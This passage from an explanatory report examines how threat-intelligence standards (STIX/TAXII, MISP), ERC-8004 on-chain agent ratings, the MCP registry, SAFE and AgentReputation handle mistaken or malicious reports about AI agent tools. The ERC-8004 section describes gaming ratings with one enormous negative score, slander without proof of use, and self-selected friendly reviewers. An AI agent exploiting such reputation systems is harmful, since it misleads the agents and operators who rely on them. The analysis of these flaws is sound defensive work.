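STIX also has no simple way to report that a listed tool worked well. A "sighting" records only that someone saw what the indicator describes, which here is contact with the server's domain. If a monitoring system files sightings automatically, every successful use of the currency server could produce one, and a careless reader might take these as further evidence of malice.

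#### What a receiver cannot undo

Only the creator can revoke a record, and revocation is permanent. If the travel agency discovers its mistake and revokes the indicator, TAXII users learn of this when they next fetch the data. TAXII 2.1 reserves a place for a system for pushing updates to subscribers but doesn't define one.

OASIS lets receivers decide what to do with a revoked record. In one of its examples, a receiver deletes the record but keeps some details about it, so it can recognise and ignore an older copy that arrives later. A receiver that kept no details would list the currency server again when the older copy arrived.

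Revoking an indicator also doesn't revoke altered copies of it. A pool that adds a comment to the indicator must give its version a new identifier and becomes that version's creator, so the travel agency can't revoke it. The pool should link its version to the original, but the standard doesn't require this.

A receiver that knows an indicator is wrong can publish an "opinion", a separate record that gives its level of disagreement on a fixed scale and can include the reasons. OASIS mentions false positives as a use for opinions but lets each community decide how to interpret them. The indicator stays in force for anyone who doesn't read the opinion.

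#### What a summary loses

Suppose an agent reads the careful record and tells another agent, "The travel agency reported this server." The message leaves out the low confidence, the end date and the fifteen-second connection. It also leaves out the identifier, so the recipient can't match the message to other copies or look for a revocation.

Even a summary that keeps the confidence level can distort it. When STIX confidence scores are converted to low, medium and high, a score of 30 becomes "medium". Converting "medium" back to a number gives 50.

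Under STIX's rules, an agent that republishes a record with omissions creates a new record and becomes responsible for it, but no such rule applies to chat messages. Agents could avoid much of the information loss by including the original record's identifier in any summary and fetching the current record before acting on the summary.

#### Use in practice

Some software supports these optional fields. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* has tests for sharing confidence levels, opinions, sightings and new versions. Among commercial platforms, ServiceNow's *Threat opinions* describes support for opinions, and EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* covers importing confidence values. These documents don't show how often reporters fill in the fields, and many entries in the threat feeds described earlier had barely any description.

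### Warning lists and decay in MISP

MISP's warning lists contain well-known addresses and domains that are likely to be false positives, such as public DNS servers and popular websites. MISP warns the user when a new indicator matches an entry on these lists, and the user can exclude matches from the data sent to firewalls. The lists would have caught many of the feed entries for GitHub and Dropbox, but probably not one for the currency server.

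MISP can also reduce an indicator's score with age. With straight-line decay over 30 days, an indicator that starts at 80 falls to 40 after 15 days, and a new sighting restarts the decay. Decay doesn't delete the indicator, so it protects the currency server only from users who ignore low-scoring indicators. Users can mark a sighting as a false positive, so satisfied customers don't appear to confirm a listing.

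### ERC-8004: public ratings without an appeal

*ERC-8004* originally gave the rated agent some control over who could review it. In the August 2025 draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorised a client to give feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft published by Ethereum kept this rule and added scores from 0 to 100.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that the contracts now in use let any account rate any agent except one that it owns or operates, without proof that the two have ever dealt with each other. The earlier rule would have stopped strangers from slandering the currency server, but a malicious server could have authorised only its friends to rate it, or let an authorisation expire before the client noticed any harm.

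#### What a rating proves

A rating identifies the reviewer's account but doesn't establish that the reviewer observed anything. On each of the three blockchains studied, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid and left out the proof, but on the Base blockchain only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of transfer these payments normally use.

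The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. A single rating can destroy an agent's reputation, because the contract accepts enormous positive or negative ratings and its summary function returns a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. People who use the ratings can avoid this by choosing which reviewers to count, but the services meant to help them choose did not yet exist when the researchers examined the registries.

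Honest reports can also distort an average. The specification lets reviewers record response times in milliseconds, so a booking agent could accurately report a timeout as 15,000. If the currency server also had nine ratings of 90 out of 100, averaging all ten records would give 1,581, and the timeout would make the server look excellent. Readers can filter by type of rating, but reviewers use different scales even within the same type.

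#### Revocation and reply

A reviewer can revoke a rating, which flags it without deleting it. The contract's average then excludes the rating, but other services can still use it. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* removes revoked ratings from an agent's feedback score but counts them in a separate reliability score, on the reasoning that many revocations suggest unreliability. Under that rule, someone who falsely accused the currency server and then withdrew the accusation could still lower its overall score.

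Anyone, including the currency company, can see the ratings and publish a response to each. A response doesn't change the average, and nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. The company may also have to reply in several places. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum proposal for joining the registries, reports that more than 23 blockchains keep separate records and describes one agent that has three unconnected scores.

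Ethereum's draft specification includes another registry that might serve as a way to appeal. An agent's owner can ask a validator to check the agent's work and record the result publicly. The currency company could use this to show that its server converts long batches correctly. But the owner chooses the validator, so readers would need to know whether the validator is independent. By 13 May 2026, no such registry was running on the three blockchains studied.

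#### Proposed repairs

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends replacing the average rating with a median or a trimmed mean, limiting the influence of each reviewer and each group of accounts with a common funder, and requiring every rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. An attacker would then need about half of the counted ratings to control a median. The paper also suggests that reviewers put down a stake, which they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating.

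Proof of payment would stop strangers from rating a service they had never used, but it wouldn't have stopped the booking agents, which had called the currency server. A rival could also buy one cheap conversion and lie about it. A stake would require a way to settle disputes, which the registries lack.

### The MCP registry

The official MCP registry records who published a server, where to find it and which versions exist. Publishers must first prove they control the GitHub account or domain in the server's name. This helps agents avoid impostors, but the registry doesn't rate servers.

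Its maintainers can mark a server as deleted for reasons such as malware or spam. They don't remove servers for being buggy, so the currency server would stay listed after a timeout. A publisher who disagrees with a removal can object on the project's GitHub page.

The official registry leaves ratings to other directories, which copy its records and can add their own judgments. A directory could therefore list the currency server as malicious while the registry still lists it as active. Neither entry would prove whether the server is malicious, since the directory might be wrong and an active listing doesn't mean anyone has found the server safe.

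### SAFE: incident reports between companies

The draft for SAFE concerns incidents at companies more than the reputations of individual tools. The Linux Foundation compares it to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and work out what went wrong, with an emphasis on learning over blame. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records of them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft sets deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

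Those records could make later corrections much easier than they were for DigiCert, which couldn't tell which of its checks were faulty. But a short deadline leaves little time to find the cause of a failure, so some early notices will blame the wrong tool. The announcement doesn't explain how members would retract a mistaken notice, or whether the operator of a suspected tool counts as an affected organisation.

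A mistake could matter more if SAFE publishes detection rules and machine-readable policies, as its backers suggest it might, because agents could load them automatically, as a firewall loads a threat feed. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes a security executive who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because companies rarely publish them. Near misses may also be harder to interpret, since an agent that fails to reach a system may have been attempting something harmful or may just have had a slow connection.

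### AgentReputation: separate records for separate work

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate reputation for each type of work an agent does. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. Another has completed only 50, with an 88% success rate, but has also done 30 expert-reviewed security audits with an 85% success rate. With a single overall score, the first agent would probably rank higher for an important security audit, but with separate reputations the second would. Separate reputations should also make it harder for an agent to earn trust at one skill and exploit it at another.

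Each result would enter the system as a record with seven fields:

$$e = \langle \text{agent}, \text{task}, \text{regime}, \text{outcome}, \text{strength}, \text{timestamp}, \text{integrity} \rangle$$

The regime is the method used to check the work, and the strength indicates how informative that method is and how well it resists manipulation. For example, expert review rates as stronger than an automated test. The integrity field records later disputes, reversals and penalties. If a pool adapted this format to tools, it could record the currency server's timeout as weak evidence about long batches, and any reversal would stay attached to the original report.

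The record has no field for the person or program that did the check. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that checkers make mistakes and may collude with agents, and they want the system to take each checker's past reliability into account, which would require every record to identify the checker. The proposal also requires agents to put down collateral that they can lose for poor work, but it doesn't require a deposit from checkers, so a false verdict could cost an agent money without costing the checker any. The researchers haven't tested the design, and they list how to measure a check's strength among the unsolved problems.

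### Who can order a correction

Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government sets out who can act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations. Who can act depends on how much governance the interacting agents share. The study's framework covers agents run by a single organisation, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority.

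How easily the currency server's record can be corrected depends on who shares the reports. If only the travel agency's own agents use the pool, the agency can delete the entry and clear its agents' notes. If several companies share the pool, the agency can correct its own agents but needs the others to correct theirs, so the companies would have to agree in advance on deadlines for retractions and appeals. In an open system such as ERC-8004, nobody can order other agents to stop using a withdrawn report.

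Reid and colleagues advise organisations to recognise the limits of their control. They also identify a gap in standards for agent identity, which matters to any pool that tracks its reporters' errors.

### The costs of provenance and notice

Naming the first observer can expose it. OASIS lets creators stay anonymous, and a company may have good reasons to. The record of the timeout could reveal that the travel agency does business with the currency company, and an attacker who learned which company had detected it might retaliate or avoid that company's agents. A pool could publish a stable pseudonym for each observer and keep its identity private. Readers could then recognise repeated reports from one observer, but they would have to trust the operator to give each observer only one pseudonym.

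Notifying the operator of a listed tool gives an honest operator a chance to correct the listing, but it can also prompt an attacker to move to a new domain. Attackers can already watch for bad ratings in the public ERC-8004 records. The risk from notice depends on the accusation. A malicious operator gains little from learning that someone found its server slow, so a pool could report timeouts immediately. For an accusation of data theft, the pool might delay notice while its members protect themselves, but it would need to limit the delay so that an innocent operator eventually gets to reply.
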